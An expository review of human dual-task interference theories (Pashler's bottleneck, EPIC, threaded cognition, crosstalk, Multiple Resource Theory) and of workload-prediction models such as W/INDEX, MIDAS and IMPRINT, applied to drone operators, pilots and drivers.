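A supervisor who feels a vibration on her wrist during a radio call has two responses to choose. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, argued that she has to choose them one after the other, even though she receives the signals through different senses and answers one by hand and the other by voice. This revives Welford's version of single-channel theory. If Pashler is right, some of the interference that Wickens attributes to shared resources is time spent waiting. Other psychologists attribute interference to confusion between similar material. Both explanations fit many of the results that support Multiple Resource Theory, so the most useful experiments are those where the explanations predict different outcomes.

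### Waiting to choose a response

In 1931 Telford found that people respond more slowly to a signal when it comes soon after another one. He named this delay the psychological refractory period, after the refractory period of a nerve cell, the brief time following an impulse when the cell is hard to excite. The comparison is loose, because a nerve cell in that state doesn't fire in response to an ordinary stimulus, while a person still responds, but late.

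Suppose a volunteer presses one of two keys according to the pitch of a tone, and names a letter that appears 50 milliseconds (ms) after the tone. Each task alone takes her 350 ms: 100 to perceive the signal, 150 to choose the response and 100 to make it. If she can choose only one response at a time, the two tasks unfold like this:

| Step | Tone | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive the signal | 0–100 ms | 50–150 ms |
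| Wait | none | 150–250 ms |
| Choose the response | 100–250 ms | 250–400 ms |
| Make the response | 250–350 ms | 400–500 ms |

She recognises the letter by 150 ms but cannot start choosing its name until 250 ms, when she has finished choosing the key. Her reaction to the letter therefore takes 450 ms, 100 ms longer than usual. If the letter had appeared together with the tone, she would have taken 500 ms, and if it had appeared 150 ms or more after the tone, she would not have had to wait. For gaps shorter than 150 ms, every millisecond taken off the gap adds a millisecond to her reaction time. Real experiments often come close to this pattern.

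Pashler tests the bottleneck idea by making one step longer and seeing which responses slow down. If choosing the key takes 50 ms longer, both responses should come 50 ms later. If only pressing the key takes longer, the response to the letter should not be delayed. Pashler and Christian tested this by asking people for either one key press or three. People took about 489 ms longer to finish three presses, but their spoken response to the other signal came only 64 ms later.

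The bottleneck account's most distinctive prediction is that making the letter harder to see slows the response less when the letter comes soon after the tone. Suppose the volunteer needs an extra 50 ms to recognise a dim letter. When the letter closely follows the tone, she recognises it at 200 ms instead of 150, but she would have been waiting until 250 anyway, so her reaction time is unchanged. When the letter comes long after the tone, her reaction time increases by the full 50 ms. Several experiments have confirmed this prediction. If both tasks drew on one supply of resources throughout, dimness should matter more when the signals are close together, because the dim letter would need more resources when the fewest were available.

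By contrast, making the second response harder to choose should delay it by the same amount at every gap. McCann and Johnston had people press keys to indicate the size of a shape, and scrambled the match between sizes and keys. This slowed responses by about 60 ms whether the gap was short or long.

These results do not rule out a resource that people could share between tasks but choose not to. Most of these experiments tell people to answer the first signal as fast as possible, which encourages them to give it all their capacity. Pashler therefore asked people to give two tasks equal priority. If they could share capacity, some should have done both tasks at once, more slowly, when the signals arrived together. Instead, some people made their two responses as a pair, and most people clearly finished choosing one response before the other. He accepts that a single study cannot settle the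 matter.

#### A different border between thinking and acting

The delay appears with many combinations of senses and responses, including pairs of responses made by hand and voice, hand and foot, or hand and eye movement. Pashler found no clear evidence that the delay is longer when both signals use the same sense. This is hard to test because changing the sense usually also changes how naturally the signal matches its response.

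He also divides mental operations differently from Wickens, who groups thought with perception and separates both from choosing an action. In an experiment by Carrier and Pashler, people responded to one signal and then recalled the second word of a memorised pair. Pairs that people had studied less took longer to recall, and the extra time was the same at every gap. By the logic above, recall itself had to wait for the first task. Ruthruff and colleagues found the same for mentally rotating a character. Yet people could search a display for a green T among green Os and red Ts while choosing a response to a tone, almost as accurately as when the tasks did not overlap.

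On this evidence, a supervisor can notice a warning light while she chooses a command, but cannot recall a call sign in the same fraction of a second. Wickens' grouping predicts no such difference, because he separates both noticing and recalling from choosing a command.

Pashler's account is broader than strict single-channel theory because he accepts other limits. People have trouble doing two difficult perceptual tasks that use the same sense, making two unrelated sequences of hand movements, or producing two rhythms at once. They also respond more slowly when they have to be ready for two tasks, even if the signals come far apart. A researcher who compares dual-task performance with performance on one task alone therefore counts this slowing as interference. This weakens many of the comparisons used to support separate resources, and Pashler recommends comparing short gaps between signals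 with longer ones instead.

Pashler's bottleneck theory is harder to apply to long tasks such as tracking, because researchers usually average performance over seconds or minutes. When a person shifts her priorities and trades tracking against arithmetic along a smooth curve, as Navon and Gopher describe, she may be dividing a resource, or she may be giving each task a different share of her time at the bottleneck. Pashler compares this second possibility to two households that "share" a plumber who works at one house in the morning and at the other in the afternoon. The pianists who repeated speech while playing do not refute the theory either, since two tasks that need the bottleneck only now and then can fit into each other's gaps. That explanation is plausible, but average performance cannot confirm it because it does not show when each task used the bottleneck.

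### Does practice remove the delay?

Pashler knew of no evidence that practice makes the delay disappear, though he thought the question needed more study. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, gave students about 2,000 trials on each of two tasks. The students said "one", "two" or "three" when they heard a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show where an O appeared in a row. When they did both tasks, the tone and the O came at the same moment. The researchers asked them to treat the tasks as equally important, let them answer in any order and paid them for speed. These were the average reaction times:

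| Task | Session 2, alone | Session 2, both | Session 5, alone | Session 5, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 604 ms | 725 ms | 445 ms | 456 ms |
| Pressing a key | 306 ms | 352 ms | 279 ms | 283 ms |

By the fifth session the decrements had shrunk to 11 ms and 4 ms, neither of which was statistically significant. A bottleneck could still explain this, because students pressed the key so much sooner than they spoke that they may have finished choosing the key before they began choosing the word.

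The researchers saw this, so in another experiment they made the key task harder by using four positions and scrambling which finger went with each. The two tasks then took about the same time. After six sessions, five of the eleven new students showed almost no interference, averaging 451 ms with both tasks and 437 ms with one. Four others still took 693 ms with both and 528 ms with one. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that these four were cautious and held back one task until they had dealt with the other. They may also have been less able, because students who were slow at a single task tended to show more interference.

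In a further experiment, the students from the first had to answer the tone before the O, which appeared 50 to 1,000 ms after the tone. The delay returned, and errors on the key task rose from 2.6% to 12% as the gap shrank. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that people can postpone a response to follow instructions, which can look like a fixed bottleneck. This objection is serious because most experiments on the refractory period have given such instructions. But Pashler could point to a few that had not, and their results still favoured a bottleneck.

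*Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) reports two experiments designed to remove factors that might have masked interference in the earlier work. In both, doing two tasks at once worsened performance by a statistically significant amount.

*Learning to achieve perfect timesharing* (2005) defends the bottleneck in another way. It uses ACT-R, a computer model of the mind whose central processor applies one rule at a time. In the model, practice shortens the bottleneck to at most 50 ms, the time needed to apply one rule, and often to much less. For a similar experiment by Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry, the predicted loss was often under 10 ms. The losses that Schumacher and colleagues measured, 11 ± 10 ms and 4 ± 4 ms, are equally compatible with a bottleneck this short and with no bottleneck.

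Practice can therefore make the delay negligible for some people doing simple tasks, whether or not a trace of it remains. Drone operators benefit less, because they seldom respond to the same few signals thousands of times.

### Processors that serve one task at a time

Schumacher's co-authors David Meyer and David Kieras had a theory that predicted perfect time-sharing. *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) presents it as a framework for computer models called EPIC (executive-process interactive control). An EPIC model does a task by applying rules such as "if the tone is low, say one", and it can apply rules for several tasks at once. Interference arises outside the central processor that applies these rules, because the eyes can look at only one place and the voice can say only one word at a time. Other rules schedule the tasks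 and can hold back one response until the other is finished, which produces the refractory period in EPIC.

Byrne and Anderson (2001) built a version of ACT-R with modules for perception and movement similar to EPIC's. The modules run in parallel, but each one, including the central module, handles only one thing at a time. This version also reproduces the refractory period, including some finer details that EPIC had explained. A model with a central bottleneck and a model without one can therefore fit the same reaction times.

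Threaded cognition, which Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen published in 2008, extends ACT-R to people who switch between several goals. Each task is a thread of steps. A step occupies a module, such as vision or memory, until it finishes, and a step from another thread that needs the same module has to wait. The theory does not require a general pool of effort.

An invented example shows how such a queue produces interference. A supervisor hears a question about one drone while a symbol for another flashes on her screen. She needs 200 ms to take in each message and 300 ms to recall a fact about each drone. She can listen and look simultaneously, so she has taken in both messages by 200 ms, but she can recall only one fact at a time. She recalls the fact about the first drone by 500 ms and the fact about the symbol's drone by 800 ms. With only the symbol to deal with, she would finish at 500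 ms, so the queue for memory delays her by 300 ms.

Now suppose that both messages are on the screen, and she can read only one at a time. She reads the first by 200 ms and the second by 400 ms. Her memory is busy with the first drone until 500 ms, so she recalls the second fact by 800 ms, the same time as with speech. If recall took only 100 ms, she would finish at 400 ms with speech and at 500 ms with text.

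Wickens' scheme is simpler to apply than a queue model because an extra shared resource always raises the expected interference. In a queue model, the effect of sharing vision depends on when each module is busy, so a designer needs to know the duration and order of every step. This requires far more information about the work but makes the predictions more precise.

Wickens notes that both EPIC and threaded cognition use the idea of multiple resources within perception. Their separate modules serve much the same purpose as his separate resources, except that a module is either free or occupied, while a person can divide a resource between tasks.

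### Confusion between similar contents

Two tasks can also interfere because their contents get mixed up. Some psychologists call this crosstalk, the engineering term for one telephone line picking up the conversation on another.

Hirst and Kalmar (1987) had people follow a different stream of speech in each ear. In one task, people checked that a series of letters spelled a given word, and in another, they checked that each number was two more than the one before. They did much worse when they had the same kind of task in both ears than when they had letters in one and numbers in the other. Wickens' four dimensions cannot explain this difference, since every stream was heard, verbal and held in memory.

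Navon and Miller (1987) showed people four words at once and asked them to look for a boy's name in one pair and a city in the other. People were slower to answer about the names when the city pair contained a boy's name or a word related to one. Navon and Miller attribute this to "outcome conflict", in which one task produces something that harms the processing of the other. The conflict depends on what the words mean, not on how much of a resource the search uses.

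Crosstalk could also account for some of the best evidence for separate codes. In Brooks' experiment, people who pointed to answers while holding a diagram in mind may have had trouble because they confused positions on the page with positions in the diagram. To separate this explanation from Wickens', a researcher would have to keep the codes the same and vary only how similar the tasks' contents are, as Hirst and Kalmar did.

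Pashler doubts that confusion matters much outside such extreme cases. Hirst and Kalmar's listeners had to keep partial results in short-term memory, where similar items are known to interfere. In Navon and Miller's experiment, a boy's name could appear in the wrong place, so people had to check a word's location as well as its meaning. Confusion also cannot explain the refractory period, which delays people by hundreds of milliseconds even when the tasks are as different as pressing a key for a tone and naming the highest digit on a screen. Pashler and O'Brien found about the same delay with two identical tasks as with two different ones.

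*A Summary of Resource Theories from a Behavioral Perspective* adds that theories of confusion are too vague to predict performance on specific pairs of tasks, and perhaps for that reason have inspired few new experiments. Wickens accepts confusion as a separate mechanism and gives the example of a person who has to perceive some digits while remembering others. A supervisor who reads one drone's altitude while remembering another's has the same problem. A designer who only counts shared resources will not see why this is harder than reading an altitude while remembering a name.

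### Can resources explain anything?

*Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* (Navon, 1984) questioned the idea of resources, which Navon had helped to formalise with Gopher. The title refers to a folk tale in which a traveller makes soup from a stone while villagers supply all the ingredients that give it flavour. Navon argued that many results psychologists took as signs of a limited resource are just as likely without one. He also found severe restrictions on three tests that were supposed to be especially diagnostic, all based on how task difficulty interacts with available resources. Wickens' use of difficulty insensitivity relies on similar reasoning.

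Explaining interference by shared resources risks being circular. A theorist can say that two tasks share a resource if they interfere and use different resources if they don't, when the only evidence is whether they interfere. Navon thought this tolerable if the concept of resources explains and predicts a wide range of observations, but wrote that resources may otherwise be "excess baggage".

Critics have continued to make this complaint. *A Summary of Resource Theories from a Behavioral Perspective* warns that multiple resources could become a collection with no internal coherence. In *The Editor's Challenge*, Hommel objects to psychological concepts that only relabel an observation in more abstract terms, and he challenges cognitive resources first. In *Always in (partner) action?*, Stasch, Mack and Hilla (2025) write that Multiple Resource Theory mainly describes losses in performance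 without giving a mechanism for them.

Wickens partly answers this objection by fixing four dimensions in advance. He cannot explain Hirst and Kalmar's results by adding one resource for letters and another for numbers, so he has to concede that something else is involved. He can also make predictions about tasks that nobody has yet combined. If people tracked a target worse while making verbal decisions than while making equally difficult spatial ones, the result would count against his theory.

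Fixing the dimensions stops theorists from inventing resources at will, but it does not remove the circularity altogether. Researchers still decide which resources a task uses, how much it demands and what people's priorities were, and they can revise each of these after seeing the data. In one driving study, Wickens' model predicted poorly how well drivers kept in their lane. He offered two reasons: that version of the model left out ambient vision, and the drivers protected lane keeping at the expense of their other tasks. Both are reasonable, and a researcher could check the second by instructing drivers to prioritize another task. Without such a check, researchers can explain away almost any failed prediction about a single task by appealing to people's priorities.

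### Is the bottleneck just a scarce resource?

Wickens regards Pashler's theory as a version of multiple resource theory based mainly on the distinction between stages, not as a true rival. On his reading, people have more resources for perceiving and thinking than for choosing responses. They have very few for choosing responses, so they must handle demanding tasks nearly one at a time.

Wickens can keep the refractory period within his theory by assuming that the supply of resources for choosing responses is small enough to fit the data. He can then explain both a person who chooses strictly in turn and one who divides her capacity between two choices, whereas Pashler could not explain the second. But because Wickens can explain either result, neither tests his claim unless he says beforehand how small the supply is and whether people can divide it.

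The reading also does not fit all of Pashler's evidence. Carrier and Pashler found that recalling a word has to wait too, but Wickens assigns memory to the resources he considers more plentiful. To explain that result, he would have to assign recall to the scarcer resources, which would change where he divides thought from action. Wickens' distinction between codes also suggests that a spoken response should compete less with a key press than another key press would, whereas Pashler thinks the bottleneck is the same however people respond.

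A mixed account may be closer to the truth. Wickens and colleagues took that view in 2003, when some of their drone-simulator data fitted strict single-channel theory, some fitted a single pool of resources and some fitted multiple resources.

### Where the predictions differ

| Test | Bottleneck | Confusion | Multiple resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a spoken response and a key press at once | One choice waits for the other | Little loss if the contents differ | Less loss than with two key presses |
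| Recall a fact while choosing another response | Recall waits | Loss depends on how similar the contents are | Little loss, since thought and action use different resources |
| Follow two streams of numbers instead of one of numbers and one of letters | Same delay | Greater loss | Same loss |
| Practise both tasks for days | Delay shrinks, but some remains | No clear prediction | Loss shrinks as demand falls |

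EPIC differs from the bottleneck account in the last row because in EPIC the delay can disappear. Recent direct tests of these differences seem scarce, but a new German study examined the effect of practice. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026), people repeated two tasks over up to 12 days and learned to do both faster and without errors. Torsten Schubert, a psychologist at the university in Halle who worked on the study, says the results "clearly contradict" the view that such performance proves truly parallel processing. His team concluded that the mental processes still did not run completely in parallel. This finding counts against EPIC and fits the ACT-R calculation that a short delay remains after practice, but it does not count against Wickens, who never predicted perfect time-sharing.

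Experiments with more realistic work rarely distinguish between the accounts. Stasch and colleagues had officer cadets steer with a joystick while they watched gauges, answered radio messages and managed fuel. They told the cadets to give all four tasks equal attention in some trials and to prioritise steering in others. The instruction changed how well the cadets did the individual tasks. Every account allows for this, since people can shift resources, time at a bottleneck or the order in which they handle things. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to time individual responses to overlapping signals, as Pashler does, instead of scoring each task over a 90-second trial.

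## How is overload calculated from a description of the tasks?

Measuring response times requires people to test and equipment for them to use. A designer who is still deciding whether a drone pilot should type or speak has only a list of the pilot's tasks. Wickens and others have turned Multiple Resource Theory into a calculation that starts from such a list. An analyst rates how much each task needs of each resource, adds up these demands, and adds a penalty for resource conflict. The analyst then divides the expected loss in performance between the tasks according to their priority.

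### A score from 0 to 8

In 2008, Wickens described a version of the calculation simple enough to do by hand. The analyst rates each task's demand as 0 if the person can do it automatically, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. She then counts the dimensions, out of the theory's four, on which the two tasks share a level. The two ratings and the count add up to a score between 0 and 8.

In an invented example, a pilot steers a drone by hand while watching its camera image, which is difficult, and reads short messages on a screen, which is easy. Both tasks use perception, sight and focal vision, but steering is spatial and reading is verbal. The difficult task adds 2 to the score, the easy task adds 1, and the three shared levels add 3, for a total of 6. If the pilot hears the messages instead, the tasks share only perception, and the score falls to 4.

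Two automatic tasks that share a level on all four dimensions score 4, the same as two difficult tasks that share no levels. But Wickens expects little interference when a person has capacity to spare, so the score is more useful for comparing tasks that are already demanding.

### Flying a Predator while typing

A longer version replaces the single demand rating with a demand vector, which has one number for each resource. Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues (2011) used it in *A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* to model the crew of the MQ-1 Predator, a military drone with one operator to fly it and another to run its sensors. They distinguished five resources: visual, auditory, cognitive, speech and motor. In their sample vectors, flying is rated 2 for visual demand and 1 for motor, while typed chat is rated 1 for visual, 1 for cognitive and 2 for motor. Their total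 demand is 3 + 4 = 7.

The analyst next looks up how strongly each resource that one task uses conflicts with each resource that the other uses. These values form a conflict matrix, which runs from 0 for no conflict to 1 for the greatest possible conflict:

| | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Speech | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual** | 0.8 or 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Auditory** | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
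| **Cognitive** | | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Speech** | | | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Motor** | | | | | 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 |

Two visual tasks get a value of 0.8 if their displays are close together and 1.0 if they are apart. Two manual tasks get 0.6 if the person uses a different hand for each, and 1.0 if one hand has to work controls in two places. Using one hand on a joystick with extra finger controls gets the middle value.

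Suppose the chat screen is separate from the flight display, and the pilot types with one hand while flying with the other. The analyst puts chat's demands in the columns and flying's demands in the rows. The visual row contains 1.0 for chat's visual demand, 0.6 for its cognitive demand and 0.6 for its motor demand. The motor row contains only 0.6, for chat's motor demand. The conflict score is the sum of these four values, 2.8.

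She cannot simply add 2.8 to 7, because the two parts have different ranges. Demand can reach 30, if both tasks need 3 of every resource, while conflict can reach only 10.6, the sum of the largest values in the matrix. Wickens and colleagues give both parts the same maximum by multiplying conflict by 30/10.6, or about 2.83:

total interference = total demand + 2.83 × conflict

For flying and typing, this gives 7 + 2.83 × 2.8 ≈ 14.9.

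Finally, the analyst divides the total between the tasks in inverse proportion to their importance. If the pilot treats flying as four times as important as chat, the analyst assigns a fifth of the interference, about 3.0, to flying and the other 11.9 to chat. The units are arbitrary, so these numbers cannot be converted to metres off course or seconds of delay.

The paper's matrix can also be used to calculate what would happen if the pilot talked instead of typing, although the paper does not do this. If voice communication has demands of 1 for auditory, 1 for cognitive and 2 for speech, the total demand stays at 7. The visual row contributes 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.7, and the motor row contributes nothing. The total is 7 + 2.83 × 1.7 ≈ 11.8, about a fifth lower than for typing.

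Part of this reduction comes from perception. Looking at two distant screens has a conflict value of 1.0 and looking while listening has a value of 0.7, but moving the screens together would alone lower the value to 0.8. This is consistent with the experiments in which most of the advantage of sound came from not having to look back and forth.

### The missing half of the matrix

The printed matrix has values only on and above its diagonal, so the result depends slightly on which task the analyst puts in the rows. For example, chat needs thought and flying needs the hands, but the cell where these two demands meet is blank when flying is in the rows. If the analyst swaps the tasks, that cell has a value and a different one is blank. The conflict score for typing is then 2.7, and its total is 14.6 instead of 14.9. The total for voice stays at 11.8.

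An analyst can remove this dependence by copying the values into the lower half of the matrix. The maximum conflict is then 16.5, and the weight becomes 30/16.5, or about 1.82. The table below shows the totals under each method, with an extra column for an expert who rates listening as 2 instead of 1. These totals follow from the matrix and rules in the 2011 paper but do not appear in it.

| Method | Typed chat | Voice | Voice, listening rated 2 |
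|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half, flying in the rows | 14.9 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Upper half, flying in the columns | 14.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Both halves | 14.1 | 13.2 | 14.2 |

When the analyst uses both halves of the matrix, the advantage of voice shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.9. One reason is that the total now includes the conflict between speaking and moving a control, whose cell was blank when flying was in the rows. The matrix sets this conflict at 0.8, higher than the 0.6 for using both hands. This is hard to reconcile with Wickens' distinction between codes, which implies that speech should disturb manual control less than another manual task does.

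The last column matters more for a designer because it shows that voice goes from slightly better than typing to slightly worse if one expert raises one rating by one point. A difference of about a point between two designs is therefore too small to justify choosing one over the other.

### A test with drivers

Horrey and Wickens (2003), in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness*, compared the predictions of an earlier version of the model with how much performance actually fell when people did two tasks at once. This version has eight resources: focal vision, ambient vision, and separate spatial and verbal resources for each of hearing, thought and response.

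Twenty-five people drove in a simulator through a city, on straight country roads and on curved country roads while reading back phone numbers of 4, 7 or 10 digits. The numbers appeared on a head-up display 7 degrees below the horizon or on a screen 38 degrees away near the middle of the dashboard, or came through the car's speakers. The three kinds of road and three ways of presenting the numbers made nine conditions. The researchers told the drivers to put safe control and avoiding hazards first.

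Horrey and Wickens then calculated an interference score for each condition and checked how closely the drivers' decrements followed a straight line when plotted against it:

| Measure | Share of the variance explained |
|---|---|
| Time to respond to a sudden hazard | 98% |
| Time to begin reading back the number | 85% |
| Lane keeping | 2% |

The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. Hazards were rare, so the researchers averaged the results for each of the three kinds of road, which left only three points. Even if the predictions had nothing to do with the results, three points would fit a straight line this well about one time in eleven.

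The 85% is better evidence because it uses all nine conditions. Wickens gave 92% for this task in 2008, without explaining the difference.

The model also makes only six different predictions for the nine conditions. Under the published rules, conflict depends on which resources a task uses, not on how much of each it needs. All three kinds of driving use the same four resources, and both visual displays use the same three. Conflict can therefore take only two values, one for phone numbers that people see and one for those they hear, so the conditions test only the distinction between sight and hearing. City driving and curved roads also have the same total demand, so the model makes the same predictions for both.

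Horrey and Wickens also rated the spoken phone numbers as more demanding than the written ones, with a total demand of 6, compared with 3 for the head-up display and 4 for the dashboard screen. Perhaps they reasoned that a listener has to remember the digits. The higher rating offsets some of the advantage that the conflict matrix gives to sound.

#### Why did the model fail for lane keeping?

Horrey and Wickens concluded that the drivers protected their steering at the expense of the other tasks. But the drivers had been told to prioritize avoiding hazards as well as steering, and their responses to hazards still slowed. The model could not have predicted that they would protect their steering but not their responses to hazards.

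The vectors in the 2003 paper include ambient vision for every kind of driving, so Wickens' other explanation, that this version lacks ambient vision, does not fit the paper. Horrey and Wickens describe ambient vision as essentially spatial, yet in their matrix it conflicts more with verbal thought (0.7) than with spatial thought (0.5), which may be a printing error.

### The engineering tools

Engineers had used calculations of this kind since the 1980s. Most of the tools arrange tasks on a timeline, so that an analyst can see when two of them overlap. One of the simplest is TLAP (time-line analysis and prediction). According to Harris and Scott (2024), in *Development and Proof of Concept of a Predictive Model of Flight Deck Cognitive Workload*, it does not depend on a theory of attention and simply adds a penalty when a person has to do several tasks at once. Four other tools use the idea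 of separate resources more directly:

| Tool | How it describes workload | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| VACP (visual, auditory, cognitive, psychomotor) | Rates the demand on four channels | Weighing options early in a design |
| W/INDEX (workload index) | Adds conflicts between resources, and separates spatial from verbal | Judging whether new equipment would reduce workload |
| MIDAS (Man-Machine Integration Design and Analysis System) | Combines demands with conflict values to get a load for each of four channels | Designing cockpits before anyone builds them |
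| IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool) | Simulates a mission and plots workload over time | Estimating the staff and training that a new weapon system needs |

MIDAS, which the US Army and NASA developed, gives the analyst less freedom to choose the numbers. The analyst describes each activity by choosing attributes from a fixed list rather than rating its difficulty directly, and the software looks up the demand and conflict values for those attributes (Staveland, 1994, *Man-Machine Integration Design and Analysis System (MIDAS) Task Loading Model (TLM)*). In the version Staveland chose, the software multiplies demands by conflict values instead of adding the two.

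The Predator model adds conflict to demand, so a conflict between two resources adds the same amount whether a task needs 1 or 3 of them. When a model multiplies conflict by demand, the same conflict adds more if the tasks are demanding and nothing if one of them makes no demand. Multiplying is closer to Wickens' view that separate resources matter mainly when a person is overloaded.

### Which part of the calculation does the work?

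The evidence is mixed on whether an analyst with limited time should spend it on rating demand or on working out conflicts. Wickens, Larish and Contorer (1989), in *Predictive Performance Models and Multiple Task Performance*, compared the assumptions behind five models with performance in a simulated helicopter. They found that rating the demand of each task mattered most, and that the benefit of assuming multiple resources was uncertain.

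Sarno and Wickens (1995), in *Role of Multiple Resources in Predicting Time-Sharing Efficiency*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Sixteen people in a basic flight simulator tracked a target, monitored a display and made decisions. The decision task had 16 versions, which varied in whether people saw or heard the information, whether it was spatial or verbal, whether the decision was easy or hard, and whether people answered by hand or by voice. Combining the tasks worsened only the tracking. People tracked better when they answered by voice and when the decisions were easy. It made no significant difference whether they saw or heard the information, or whether it was spatial or verbal.

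The researchers then tested TLAP, VACP and W/INDEX against the tracking results. The three models explained between 56% and 84% of the variance across the 16 versions. Sarno and Wickens concluded that a model should keep some form of multiple resources, though they could not say which form was best. They also concluded that rating the demand of tasks was less important.

The same models explained only 10% to 40% of the variance in an earlier data set. This lower range is a better guide to what a designer can expect, because she wants to predict work that nobody has measured yet.

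A shorter report, Sarno and Wickens (1992), in *Predictive Workload Models and Multiple-Task Performance*, also tested the three models on 16 conditions. The models explained between 61% and 77%, with TLAP doing best. This is a problem for the theory if TLAP only penalises overlap. Sarno and Wickens also built a hybrid from the assumptions that worked best, and it explained 85%. A model built this way should fit the existing data well, so a better test would be how well it predicts new data.

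Staveland used the data from Sarno and Wickens' experiment to tune MIDAS. He tried rating demand on scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 4 and 0 to 10. The finer scales did not predict tracking any better, but raising the penalty for conflicts generally improved the predictions. These results support the 1995 conclusion, but not independently, because they come from the same data. Staveland also tested 324 versions of his model against only 16 conditions, so the best version probably did well partly by chance.

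When he tried the versions on two other experiments, the results were erratic. In one experiment, when the predicted load was higher, people responded more slowly if they got a cue about the coming task but faster if they got no cue. He could not explain the reversal. Each comparison included only four tasks, too few to show a reliable trend.

The studies may disagree because each part of the model can explain differences in performance only when the experimenter varies what that part measures. If the tasks differ mainly in difficulty, demand ratings will predict most of the results. If the tasks are about equally hard but use different senses or responses, the conflict values will matter more. Work at a control station combines easy and hard tasks of many kinds, so an analyst probably needs both demand ratings and conflict values.

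### Planned and experienced workload

In the Predator model, Wickens and colleagues extended the calculation from a pair of tasks to a whole mission. They first read military manuals and interviewed experts to divide the mission into stages, such as flying to the target or preparing a strike. The experts estimated the total workload of each stage and how much of the time the crew used each display or control. The researchers then converted these shares of time into demands on particular resources. The conversion is rough because a pilot may look at an undemanding display for a long time.

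The final model had 71 tasks in 18 stages for the pilot and 55 tasks in 16 stages for the sensor operator. In each stage, the researchers named one task as primary and calculated its interference with each secondary task separately, weighted by how long the secondary task lasted. The model therefore leaves out interference between two secondary tasks, such as chat and radio.

IMPRINT then ran the mission and plotted the workload. The pilot's workload peaked when the pilot was moving the aircraft into position for a strike. The pilot was then dividing attention almost equally between two displays and talking or listening on the radio about 90% of the time. Wickens and colleagues suggested limiting radio conversations once the crew has decided to fire. The sensor operator's workload peaked when the operator was guiding the missile with a joystick. The operator had no conversations to cut, so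 Wickens and colleagues warned mission planners not to add any.

Some of the planned combinations turned out to be impossible. The plan might require a pilot to fly, type, listen and check the instruments in the same minute, but a person who cannot do all of this will drop something. Wickens and colleagues therefore distinguish the workload of doing everything in the plan, which they call prescriptive, from the workload of what the operator actually does, which they call descriptive. Planned workload is higher than experienced workload whenever the operator drops a task. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the reasoning around it is clear.)

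Even the typing example has this problem. Wickens and colleagues treat a conflict value of 1.0 as a sign that people cannot do two tasks at the same time, and the pilot's two distant screens have that value. She would have to look at them in turn, so the total of 14.9 describes the demands of a plan that she could not carry out as written.

The difference also makes the model harder to check. Suppose it predicts a very high workload for one stage, but the pilots rate that stage as moderate. The model may be wrong, or the pilots may have stopped reading the chat. To tell, a researcher has to record what the pilots did as well as how hard they felt they were working. A complete model would also have to predict which task they drop and for how long. Wickens and colleagues had not yet compared their predictions with performance in a Predator simulator.

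### Who chooses the numbers?

Horrey and Wickens acknowledge that setting the demands and conflict values takes expertise. Even a simpler model can be hard to apply consistently. When Harris and Scott first tried out the one they developed for airline cockpits, analysts were inconsistent in applying its nine verbs for describing a pilot's activities, especially those for checking a system's status. Harris and Scott cut the list to five.

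The analysts also had trouble deciding whether a task was perception or thought, and whether it was spatial or verbal. Checking that the throttles have closed, for example, is neither verbal nor really spatial. Harris and Scott added a third code, "symbolic", for such cases. The conflict values depend on these classifications, so two analysts who classify a task differently will get different results from the same matrix.

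In their model, the analyst adds the demands of two simultaneous tasks, multiplies the sum by a conflict value between 1.1 and 2.0, and then adds points for conditions such as turbulence. For a single task, the analyst multiplies the demand by a fixed 1.5, because early predictions for single tasks were too low.

This correction can lower the predicted workload when the pilot gets an extra task. Harris and Scott rate the manual control of an aircraft's path at 8, and give 3 points for conditions on an early approach in light turbulence. If we combine these figures, the predicted workload of flying alone is 8 × 1.5 + 3 = 15. If the pilot also listens to an easy message, with a demand of 1 and a conflict value of 1.2, the predicted workload is (8 + 1) × 1.2 + 3 = 13.8. Harris and Scott do not discuss this case, and they call their model an early version.

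Harris and Scott compared their predictions with workload ratings for landing a Boeing 777 when the pilots cannot see the runway. A captain and two other pilots supplied the task information and the workload estimates. Once smoothed over ten small tasks at a time, the predictions rose and fell roughly in line with the ratings. Harris and Scott have yet to test the match statistically or with more pilots.

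Other models have usually predicted performance better than how hard people feel they are working. Harris and Scott cite a 2013 review by Wickens and others in which the average correlations with measured workload ranged from 0.21 to 0.61, so the models explained between about 4% and 37% of the variance. Derrick and Wickens' results suggest that this is partly because people's ratings and their performance respond to different features of the same tasks. A designer should therefore decide whether she wants to predict performance or perceived workload before she chooses a model.

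### A ranking without a limit

The model cannot supply a red line, a score above which a job is too much for one person, because Wickens intends its predictions only as relative. The Predator calculation does not show whether a pilot starts to fail at 10, 15 or 20. MIDAS has the same limit. Staveland's scale runs to 100, but he sets its values by comparing tasks with each other, so a high number means only that a task is demanding compared with the rest.

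A single total also doesn't show which resource is in short supply. In the theory as Wang and Pinto (2023) describe it in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, performance declines when any one resource is overloaded. But the Predator model adds the demands on all five resources, so a pilot with no visual capacity left can have the same total demand as one with a moderate load on sight and hearing. An analyst should therefore check the demand on each resource as well as the total.

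According to Wickens, organisations have nevertheless used tools like IMPRINT and MIDAS to help decide how many people a crew needs. A ranking can help with this decision. For example, if a one-person station with voice communication scores far lower than one with typed chat, the designer knows which to build first. But she has to measure how well people perform in a simulator to find out whether one person can do the job at all.

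This is even more important when one person controls several drones. Wickens and colleagues tried to extend the Predator model to that case, but they needed further assumptions about how an operator switches between aircraft and supervises them. They left the results out of their paper.

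## What happened when one person controlled several drones?

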